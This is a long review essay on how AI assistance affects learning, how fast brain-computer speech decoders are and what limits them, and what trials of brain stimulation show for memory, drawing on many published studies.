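*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher explained a mathematics topic, the students practised it, and then they took an exam without books or computers. During practice, some students had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hint version by 127 per cent. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower on the exam, and those who had used the hint version scored about the same.

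Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning, and so were the students' own impressions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that users of the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as their classmates, while users of the hint version overestimated how well they had done.

The hints may not be the only reason the hint version prevented the loss. It also had the correct solutions, whereas the ordinary chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time. Most users of the ordinary chatbot asked for the answer, so some of the harm may have come from students copying the chatbot's mistakes. A model from late 2026 would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students might ask it for answers even more often because it is more reliable.

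Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people who lost access to an AI assistant then did worse than people who had worked without one, even though the assistant had the correct answers. Adults recruited online solved problems for about 15 minutes, some with GPT-5 and some without. Those with GPT-5 lost it without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled of two experiments on fractions, with a final sample of 585 people, they solved 71 per cent of these last problems, against 77 per cent for the others. In a reading test the figures were 76 and 89 per cent, and people who had lost the AI also skipped more questions (8 per cent against 1).

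In the fractions experiment, the loss occurred mostly among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the last problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these groups may have differed in other ways. Participants' pay also did not depend on correct answers, and people may give up less easily when more is at stake.

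In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a library (a package of ready-made code) none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower than the others, with the largest gap on questions about finding bugs. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

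Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using the assistant. Average quiz scores were 39 per cent for people who had the AI write everything, 35 per cent for those who gradually handed the work over, and 24 per cent for those who relied on it to fix their bugs. People who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, and those who requested explanations along with the code averaged 68 per cent. The two people who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood had the highest average, 86 per cent. No group had more than seven members, so the exact scores mean little, but they suggest that people can learn from a finished answer if they go on to study it.

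Experienced people might also lose skills. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without the software.

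The software may not have caused the fall. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the patients they examined *with* AI, which is also below the earlier unaided rate. The patients may have been different, or the doctors may have been busier, since the centres carried out about 70 per cent more examinations in that period. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

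### What separates gain from loss

| Trial | Would the AI do the work? | Task while the AI was available | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | No, it gave one step at a time | Learn a physics lesson | More than twice the gain from a class |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint version | No | Graded practice problems | No difference |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Yes | Graded practice problems | 17% lower |
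| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Solve problems for a flat fee | Lower in all three experiments |
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes | Finish two programs quickly | 4.15 points lower out of 27 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Yes | Learn a topic and write an essay | 0.28 SD higher |
| Fischer and colleagues, tutor throughout | There was nothing to hand in | Study for a paid test | 0.34 SD higher |

Withholding answers may explain the difference between the two chatbots in the Turkish school, but it cannot explain why students in the last two trials gained from chatbots that could give answers.

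Making learners try first does not explain the pattern either. Fischer and colleagues predicted that students would learn most if they had to read alone for ten minutes before the tutor became available. These students scored 0.13 standard deviations above those with no tutor, a difference that was not significant, and probably below those who had the tutor throughout (p = 0.066). The students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available, whereas those with constant access consulted it gradually as they read.

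People's goals fit the results better. In the trials with losses, people had problems to solve or programs to finish, and the AI could do the work for them. The Turkish students received grades for their practice work, and Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could. The Berlin students had nothing to hand in and earned money for correct test answers. Contractor and Reyes asked for an essay but told students that the main task was to learn, and only 9 per cent of those who used AI had it simply do the work. These students handed in better essays, but had lost the advantage a week later, when everyone wrote without AI.

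But the trials also taught different subjects. The Berlin students and the students in Contractor and Reyes's trial were learning facts and ideas, which a good explanation can convey, while fractions and debugging take practice. None of these trials varied the goal and the subject separately.

Even people who want to learn may learn less when they can ask an AI for help whenever they like. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis et al., 2025) compared two versions of an AI coach in a 12-week chess training programme. One gave tips only at times set by the system, and the other also gave them on request. Students who could ask for tips improved less.

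### What short trials miss

Most of these trials lasted an hour or a few sessions, and most of the tests took place the same day, so they cannot show whether a small loss grows over the years or disappears as people learn when to ask for help. They also provide little evidence on whether students would keep using a demanding AI tutor when another chatbot would give them the answer. Most participants had learned the basics before they had AI, but a child who has always had AI may never learn them.

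Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) is an observational study of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. It compared problems that AI could solve more or less easily, and work that students did with and without supervision. It concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made them more productive, while their expertise gradually eroded.

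Other findings are more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later unaided work, but not junior lawyers'. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant relation between study length and the effect of AI, but it covers university learning, not whole careers.

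A better study would test people before they start using AI and then every year with it switched off, as measuring Di Santi and Florida's drift rate requires. Such a study is becoming hard to run because so many people already use AI.

### Trained skills and general ability

In every trial with gains, people improved at what they had studied or practised. None shows a rise in general ability, meaning better performance on kinds of problem they had not studied. StudentBench comes closest, because the GRE is supposed to measure reasoning and the questions were new. But the second test covered the same concepts as the first, and the tutors worked from each student's mistakes. The six-point gain after an hour probably came more from revising algebra and improving test technique than from better reasoning.

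Earlier attempts to train general ability give little reason to expect more. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala et al., 2019) pooled research on memory exercises, video games, music and chess. People improved at the trained task and sometimes at similar ones, but the benefit for unrelated abilities was close to zero once the researchers corrected for placebo effects and publication bias.

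The evidence from ordinary schooling is more encouraging. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that each additional year raises IQ scores by about one to five points, although psychologists disagree about whether the gain reflects general intelligence or narrower skills. AI tutors might produce a similar effect if they let students learn much more in each school year. Testing this would take years of tutoring and a final exam on material unrelated to the lessons.

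Augmentation does not always require a general gain in intelligence. A biologist who learns statistics in half the usual time can do better research. Northcutt and colleagues hope for something more ambitious, which they call recursive human self-improvement, in which people learn from AI, become better at using and developing it, and then learn faster still. Their trial tests only the first step, learning from AI, and getting better at algebra will not necessarily make someone better at using or building AI tutors.

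Losses in unaided ability might spread to more kinds of tasks than gains do. Liu and colleagues suspect that quick answers make people less willing to persist with difficult problems. If so, the effect could extend to unrelated tasks, but the researchers have so far measured persistence only on the same kind of problem, minutes after taking the AI away.

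## Reading the brain: how fast decoders are and what limits them

A brain-computer interface that only records brain activity can help a person express thoughts faster, which makes an enormous difference to someone who cannot speak or move. It could help other people only if the hands and the voice limit human thinking, as Elon Musk and others have argued.

### From electrodes to sentences

The user of the best-documented speech interface is a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He joined a trial in 2023, at age 45. He could still move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, but strangers could not understand his speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system turns his attempts to speak into text.

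Surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, nerve cells there still produce commands for the lips, tongue and larynx, but the muscles respond poorly. Each electrode measures the voltage next to one or a few of these cells 30,000 times a second.

Every 20 milliseconds, a computer condenses the signal from each electrode into two numbers. One is the number of sharp dips in voltage, which occur when a nearby cell fires, and the other is the signal's strength at the frequencies typical of firing. With 256 electrodes, this makes 512 numbers each time.

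A neural network converts these numbers into speech sounds. Every 80 milliseconds it estimates the probability of each of the 39 sounds of American English, of silence, and of a "blank" that means no new sound has begun. To train the network, the researchers had the man try to say sentences shown on a screen, and used a pronunciation dictionary to list the sounds in each sentence. Nobody can tell exactly when he attempted each sound, so the training method allows for every possible timing. A full round of training takes 24 to 36 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The brain signals shift from day to day, so the software keeps adjusting the network while he uses it.

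Language models then turn the probabilities into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. A simple model, based on which words tend to follow which, keeps a set of likely sentences, and a large language model ranks them. Words appear on the screen as he speaks. When he stops, the system typically takes about 1.8 seconds to go over the whole sentence again, with most of that time spent running the language models. He can then correct the text, send it to his computer, or have a synthetic version of his former voice read it aloud.

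### What the language model adds

The network tends to confuse sounds the mouth makes in similar ways, such as "b" and "p". A language model can often correct these errors using the surrounding words.

Context helps so much because English is predictable. A letter picked at random from the alphabet carries 4.7 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 26). In ordinary English, each character carries only about one bit, according to an estimate used in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). A decoder with a good language model therefore needs the brain signal only for what the model cannot predict from context.

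The language model helps least with unusual words. The decoder can recover a predictable word from a poor signal but needs a clear signal for a surprising one, and the user has to spell out any word missing from the vocabulary, such as an uncommon name. When someone explains a new idea, the most important words may be the ones the model is least likely to predict.

When the model is wrong, its output often still reads like English. One of the man's sentences came out as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". He rated it mostly correct, but a listener could not have known which part was wrong. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) warns that if a decoder aims directly at words or meanings, the language model's predictions may outweigh the evidence from the brain. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech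 Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) notes that this raises the question of "who said what".

In the home system, the main safeguard is the man's ability to correct each sentence before the computer reads it aloud. But corrections take time, and he left about a quarter of his sentences as "mostly correct". Users of a faster system would have to choose more often between speed and saying exactly what they meant.

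### Results since 2021

The first decoder for a person who could not speak appeared in 2021 and had a vocabulary of 50 words, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, as the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced in *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*. Her system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words but got 23.8 per cent of words wrong.

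*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) reports a lower error rate, 2.5 per cent, but at half the speed. The participant, the man who later used the system at home, had twice as many electrodes in the speech area as the woman at Stanford. The decoder also needed much less training. After half an hour of practice on the first day, it got 99.6 per cent of his words right from a 50-word vocabulary. After another 1.4 hours on the second day, it got 90.2 per cent right from the full vocabulary.

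By 2026 he had used the interface at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He had produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. Without the implant, he could write about six words a minute using a head-controlled mouse.

Card and colleagues also report that the newest decoder got 99.2 per cent of words right, but this figure comes from a test in which he repeated sentences from a screen. In such tests, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent when he spoke aloud at about 31 words a minute, and was 96.5 per cent when he mouthed the words silently at about 50. He found silent speech less tiring and came to prefer it.

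In daily life only he knows exactly what he means to say, so he rated the sentences himself. He marked 53 per cent as completely correct, corrected 13 per cent and marked 26 per cent as mostly correct, which leaves about 8 per cent wrong. These figures probably understate the decoder's accuracy, because a missing plural was enough to lose the top rating and he often ran several sentences together before rating them.

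Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, announced on 28 October 2026 that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) that Neuralink has not said what kind of test it used. If the participant was repeating prompted sentences, the result cannot be compared directly with 56 words a minute in conversation.

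A month earlier a competitor, Paradromics, announced that the first user of its fully implanted device had spoken in her own words, including to her grandchildren by telephone. Unlike the system in the home study, the device does not need cables through the scalp to connect to computers. But each of these results comes from a single participant, so nobody yet knows how well a typical patient would do.

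To compare these speeds with typing and ordinary speech, it helps to convert them into bits. At five characters a word and one bit a character,

*bits per second = words per minute × 5 / 60*

| Method | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-operated mouse, same man | 6.3 | – | 0.5 |
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 5.2 |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 31.6 | 2.5% | 2.6 |
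| Card and colleagues, 2026, silent speech test | 49.7 | 3.5% | 4.1 |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, home use | 56 | Not known | 4.7 |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | – | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | – | 13 |

The last column makes no deduction for errors, so it makes the less accurate decoders look better than they are. The conversion, which assumes 5 bits a word, seems reasonable. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to measure how surprising each word was in recorded conversations, and found about 4 bits a word and about 13 bits a second.

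Another estimate puts speech at 39 bits a second across 17 languages, but it takes less account of context. A comparison between a decoder and a healthy speaker is fair only if it counts bits the same way for both.

### Copilots, imagined speech and sensors outside the skull

The man in the home study also moves a cursor by imagining hand movements. On a grid of small targets, he achieved 2.9 bits a second with the implant and 0.8 with an eye tracker, which needs no surgery. With larger targets, he did better with the eye tracker (2.6 bits a second) than with the implant (1.7).

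Several Neuralink users have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits a second typical of someone using an ordinary computer mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). This does not mean they are as fast as an advanced typist, because cursor tests usually treat every target as equally likely, while bit rates for text account for how predictable English is.

An AI copilot can make a weak signal more useful by inferring what the user is trying to do. If a paralysed person is steering a robotic arm and it drifts toward a cup, for example, the copilot can combine the decoded movement with a camera image, infer that the person wants the cup, and complete the reach and grasp. In 2025 engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that with a copilot, a paralysed participant wearing an electrode cap hit targets with a cursor at 3.9 times the usual rate. The participant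 could also move blocks with a robotic arm, which they could not do without the copilot.

The gain is large because a goal takes far fewer bits to specify than a movement. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, estimates that even a crude description of a moving body takes about 465 bits a second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times a second. Choosing one of eight objects takes only three bits, and a copilot can work out the movement.

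A person using a copilot therefore still chooses what to do but delegates the movement. Like a language model, a copilot works best when people want something predictable, but it may pull the arm toward the cup when they want to push the cup away. Angle also objects that people want to control their own bodies, and that copilots take away that control when they perform most of a movement.

Decoding imagined speech would spare users the effort of trying to move their mouths. According to He et al., it is harder to decode than attempted speech because the brain signals for different words are often less distinct, their timing is less regular, and there is no sound to check the result against. In 2025 a team at Stanford decoded imagined sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but got at best about 74 per cent of the words right.

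It also raises a problem of consent. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that a decoder must distinguish the words a person wants to say from those they read silently, hold back or just happen to think of. The Stanford team tested one remedy, a password that the user imagines to switch the decoder on. This protects private thoughts while the decoder is off, but once it is on, the user still has to keep them apart from intended speech.

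Sensors outside the skull avoid surgery but receive a weaker or less detailed signal. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people using a commercial headband achieved 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 with a mouse.

Researchers can also use brain scanners to recover the general meaning of language that a person hears or imagines. This is easy to mistake for transcription because both produce text. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) therefore insist on separate tests for choosing from a list of candidates, recovering the meaning and recovering the exact words. Results with heard language also need careful interpretation, because researchers know exactly what the person heard and when, but have no such record of a private thought.

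### Whether the body is the bottleneck

Musk has described Neuralink's long-term purpose as a link fast enough for people to live in symbiosis with AI. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. "It's just too slow." On this view, the mind produces far more than the body can express, and a direct connection would let people communicate the rest.

Zheng and Meister reply that thinking is about as slow as typing. Their evidence comes from tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, for example, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one of them takes about 65 bits. A record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives

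*65 bits / 5.5 seconds ≈ 12 bits per second*

This figure depends very little on the movements of the solution, yet it is close to the typist's 10 bits a second. Other tasks give similar results. The record for memorising binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second, and a champion at memorising packs of cards reached about 18. Professional players of the computer game StarCraft manage about 10.

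Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters instead of English. If finger speed were the only limit, they should type random letters nearly as fast, and each letter would carry several times as much information. The slowdown may come partly from unfamiliar finger movements, but it suggests that the limit lies at least partly in the brain. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, that neither the fingers nor the larynx is "a tight bottleneck".

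Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and say he could use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit.

The figure of 10 bits a second is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, and the estimates use different counting methods. An interface two or three times as fast as typing would be consistent with these estimates, but one a thousand times as fast looks very unlikely. Each measurement relies on something the person later did or reported, so it would miss any thought that left no trace in memory or behaviour.

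Two other neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, object that the limit does not apply to the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises their argument that controlling the body involves most of the neurons in the nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person processes. A person walking, for example, constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without consciously choosing to.

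This is a good reason to build high-capacity interfaces for artificial limbs, but it offers little support for Musk's case, which is about thought. Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

Angle also accepts that people make decisions at roughly 10 to 50 bits a second, but argues that an interface still has to record far more data than that. Similarly, a speed camera needs a detailed photograph to read a number plate, even though the number contains little data. In the home study, the speech system's electrodes take about 7.7 million voltage readings a second, which the computer reduces to 25,600 numbers and then decodes into about one word, or 5 bits.

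Angle also argues that experience matters. A spoken description of a room may give a blind person all the information needed to cross it, but people who want to see again want more than that. Paradromics makes high-data-rate implants, so the company profits if others agree. But Angle concedes, against that interest, that today's implants already carry enough data if they are judged only by the tasks people can complete.

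### What a person can confirm

Jiang explains that the two sides can agree on the engineering and still disagree about its benefits because "bandwidth" can mean different things. It can mean the amount of data a device records, the number of brain states a computer can distinguish in that data, or the rate at which a person can recognise and approve something as their own expression. Raising one does not automatically raise the next.

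A decoder can extract far more information from the brain than a person can convey with it. In *World's fastest brain-computer interface*, people with electrodes on their scalps looked at flickering patterns on a screen, and a computer worked out from their brain activity which pattern they were seeing. It extracted an average of 701 bits a minute, but people could convey only 183 bits a minute when they used the same signals to select targets. The best participant's signals contained 898 bits a minute more than the worst participant's, but the best participant conveyed only 47 more.

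Much of this gap came from the design of the interface. Each selection from the 32 targets could convey 5 bits and took 1.5 seconds, so nobody could exceed 200 bits a minute. A better design would raise that limit, but no design could turn most of the 701 bits into communication, because they described what was on the screen rather than what the person wanted to say.

Jiang expects better interfaces to bring large gains at first, because they bypass damaged nerves, reduce errors and let people make fewer selections. The gains should then shrink as the speed at which people form and approve thoughts becomes the limit. Jiang also argues that because brains evolved to control bodies, they would have had little use for forming intentions much faster than a body could act on them. In support, Jiang notes that brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ in size by a factor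 of thousands, perhaps because their muscles work at similar speeds.

The evolutionary argument is suggestive at best. People can daydream about things their bodies could never do, so thought need not be as slow as muscles. The argument about approval is stronger because it holds however fast people think. A decoder's words count as the user's own only if the user chose or checked them.

AI could make this requirement less visible. Suppose an assistant writes four versions of a 1,000-word letter and the user picks one by thought. The user has contributed only two bits beyond the original request, even though the interface appears to have produced 1,000 words in an instant. Checking every word would restore the user's control, but people read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, only twice the speed of an advanced typist.

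### What healthy users would gain

Healthy people can already speak faster than any of the decoders in these trials can produce words. Dictating at 160 words a minute is more than twice as fast as Neuralink's participant and nearly three times as fast as the man in the home study. Tesla North reports that Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, which would close most of the gap but be no faster than ordinary speech.

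A decoder of attempted speech is also unlikely to go much beyond that. It reads the brain's commands to the mouth, so the user still has to attempt each word at roughly the speed of speech. The man in the home study sped up when he stopped using his voice, but his illness had made speaking aloud an effort.

Even an implant that let people write much faster would save them little time when working with an AI assistant. Suppose a person types a 50-word request in 25 seconds and spends about two minutes reading a 500-word reply. Doubling the writing speed would save about 12 seconds out of 150, or 8 per cent. The person would still have to work out what to ask and whether the answer was right, neither of which depends on writing speed.

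A healthy user might still value an implant for other reasons, such as sending silent messages in a meeting or keeping a surgeon's or pilot's hands free. But a microphone, an eye tracker or a keyboard can already meet many of these needs. The operation in the home study took five hours and involved opening the skull, and the man needs about 20 minutes of help each day to connect the equipment. Fully implanted devices should reduce the daily effort, but they would still require surgery.

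The case for decoders in healthy users therefore depends on whether people form plans or meanings much faster than they can speak them. Jiang treats this as an open question.

Researchers could begin measuring the speed of thought without an implant by separating the time for thinking from the time for reporting. A participant would have three seconds to compose something new, such as a route through a large grid, and then as long as necessary to write it down. If people could regularly reproduce 100 bits of unpredictable detail, they would have been thinking at more than 30 bits a second, three times as fast as an advanced typist can type. Twenty Questions is a crude version of this test. Zheng and Meister note that a player takes a few seconds to choose one of about a million things, which is 20 bits.

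Some thoughts may fade before anyone can write them down, and only a decoder could capture those. Patients who already have temporary electrodes to locate the source of their epilepsy could take part in a test of this without extra surgery. The thoughts would have to be unpredictable, so that a language model could not guess them. Participants would also need to pick out their own decoded thoughts from plausible decoys, because the decoder might be reading brain activity that they would not recognise as theirs.

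The benchmark for a decoder is the same person's top speed when saying the same kind of material aloud. If a decoder were several times faster and participants reliably recognised its output, that would be strong evidence that Musk is right. If it only matched their speech, faster decoding would mainly benefit people who have lost the use of their voice or hands.

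## Writing to the brain: stimulation for memory, attention and the senses

Recording from the brain is easier than writing to it. A speech decoder is trained on recordings paired with known sentences, so every example comes with the right answer. The designers of a stimulator must know which pulses, at which points in a particular person's brain, will make that person see a letter or remember a word. Researchers can rarely work this out from recordings alone, so they usually have to try a pattern and see what happens.

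Tuning stimulation to each person takes a long time even with simple devices. In *Feasibility and Effectiveness of Personalized Home‐Based Neurostimulation for Teachers Experiencing Work‐Related Rumination*, Ciobotaru, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tuned a weak current for schoolteachers who could not stop worrying about work. They adjusted only the current's strength and frequency to suit each teacher's head size and level of worry. They allowed about 100 trials for each of these four variables and ran 399 sessions of 20 minutes, or 133 hours of stimulation in total. An implant with hundreds of electrodes has far more settings to tune.

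The right settings can also change from moment to moment. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, the proceedings of a meeting on brain stimulation, describes patients who recalled more words if stimulated while their brains were registering words poorly, and fewer if stimulated while their brains were registering them well.

### Four ways to stimulate

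Implanted electrodes pass a current between neighbouring contacts. Surgeons can place the electrodes at any depth, but each contact affects all the cells around it, whatever their role.

A cap can send a weak current through the scalp instead. The skin and skull divert and spread most of the current, and what reaches the brain is generally too weak to make nerve cells fire and can only make them slightly more or less likely to do so.

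In magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces a rapidly changing magnetic field, which induces currents strong enough to make brain cells fire. The technique acts mainly on the outer layer of the brain, but the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, lies deep inside. The usual solution is to stimulate an area near the surface that is strongly connected to the hippocampus, as Riddle (2026) describes in *Stronger memories through smarter stimulation*.

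Focused ultrasound can reach deep brain regions directly because sound waves from outside the head can converge on a small spot. Researchers still disagree about how the waves affect nerve cells, and there is much less evidence about its effects on memory or attention than there is for the other methods.

| Method | Surgery | Depth | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted electrodes | Yes | Any | Millimetres or less |
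| Weak current through the scalp | No | Mainly the outer brain | Several centimetres |
| Magnetic pulses | No | Mainly the outer brain | One or two centimetres |
| Focused ultrasound | Usually no | Shallow or deep | Several millimetres |

### Catching a memory lapse

The best-studied memory implants use closed-loop stimulation. *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) tested it in 25 people with severe epilepsy whose doctors had already implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures.

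At first the electrodes only recorded. In at least three sessions, each patient studied lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic as a distraction, and then said aloud as many words as they could remember. A program measured the strength of brain signals at a range of frequencies while each word was on screen, and learned which patterns tended to come before remembering and which before forgetting.

In later sessions the program estimated how likely the patient was to recall each word on the screen. On some lists, the device delivered half a second of current whenever the estimate fell below 50 per cent. On the others, the program still made estimates but the device stayed off. The researchers could therefore compare stimulated words with unstimulated words that had looked equally likely to be forgotten.

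The program is a very narrow AI and is not accurate. Given a word the patient later recalled and one the patient forgot, it rated the recalled word higher about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, made patients 15 per cent more likely to recall a word. These patients had recalled about 26 per cent of words in the recording sessions, so the gain was roughly four more words per hundred stimulated. Stimulating other areas did not help. The evidence was fairly weak, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.04 in two versions of the analysis.

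In *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues (2023) stimulated the same area in 47 patients, 14 of whom had also contributed data to the earlier paper. For 13 patients, a labelling error had scrambled the program's training data, so the current came at times unrelated to memory. Recall rose by 10.4 per cent in the 34 patients whose program worked and did not improve in the other 13. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so it is only suggestive evidence that timing matters.

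The electrode's exact position seemed to matter more. Recall rose by 28 per cent where the electrode lay closest to white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions, and by less than 2 per cent where it lay farther away. Doctors had chosen the positions to study seizures, so a device designed for memory might do better than these averages.

In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026) reported similar results from 50 patients. Closed-loop stimulation improved recall by 12.4 per cent, while randomly timed stimulation did not reliably change it. Almost all the benefit went to people with poor memories. Those who normally recalled less than about 30 per cent of the words improved by 21.5 per cent, and the others by a statistically insignificant 2.8 per cent.

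Some of this difference could be an illusion, because a patient who happens to do badly on the unstimulated lists will seem to improve on the stimulated ones. But the same illusion should have appeared with random timing, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between poor memory and improvement in that condition. A bigger concern is that the three papers share researchers and a memory task, so they are not independent replications.

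### Playing back the brain's own patterns

The current in these trials was the same for every word. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) instead tried to reproduce the activity that accompanies a successful memory. Signals in the hippocampus pass from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. The researchers used recordings from trials that the patient had answered correctly to build a model that predicts CA1's firing from CA3's. They then stimulated CA1 in the predicted pattern while the patient tried to memorise something new.

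Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes the tests on eight epilepsy patients. In the first, patients saw a simple image and, after a short delay, picked it out from four or five. Stimulation improved their performance by 37 per cent. In the second, they had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their performance by 35 per cent.

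The device helped patients store whatever picture they were looking at, using a model that took no account of what the picture showed. Hampson said the team could "write in" a patient's memory code, but the device did not supply the memory itself.

Roeder, She and colleagues, including Hampson, went on to test stimulation with specific content in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024). From each patient's recordings they derived five fixed patterns, one each for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. They applied the matching pattern while the patient looked at a picture, and tested recognition 15 to 75 minutes later.

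In 14 patients, memory improved significantly in nine of the 67 combinations of patient and category and worsened significantly in five. Nearly all the improvements were in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Patients with normal memory who received the same treatment did not improve in any category.

Roeder and colleagues had time for only six or seven trials of each matching pattern per patient. They estimated the study's statistical power at about 10 per cent, so it would have missed most real effects of the size they were looking for. The patterns were also less specific than intended. When the researchers deliberately applied the wrong one, such as the building pattern during a picture of a plant, memory still improved in seven combinations and worsened in nine.

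Stimulation may also help people with brain injuries. *Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation* (Choi, Levine and colleagues, 2026) reports better recall of personal memories in five such patients. That is too few to show how often the treatment would work, and *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review from the same year, calls memory implants "still largely exploratory".

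The epilepsy trials also compared stimulated and unstimulated items over short periods, so they do not show how years of stimulation would affect a person's unaided memory. Ethics committees would be unlikely to approve brain surgery on healthy volunteers for gains this small and uncertain, so the evidence for healthy people comes from stimulation through the skull.

### Stimulation in healthy people

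Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) has the most encouraging results. *A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network selectively improves episodic memory* (Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies with 1,009 participants. Memory for events and newly learned material improved by 0.44 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 67th percentile. The gain was similar in healthy people and patients. None of the studies reported a serious side effect.

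Attention, language and other abilities hardly changed (0.04 standard deviations). This makes it less likely that participants did better simply because they expected to or felt more alert, since either should have helped on other tests too. The treatment also worked when people received it before learning, sometimes days before. Nobody had to detect a lapse as it happened, which makes the treatment more practical than a closed-loop implant in that respect.

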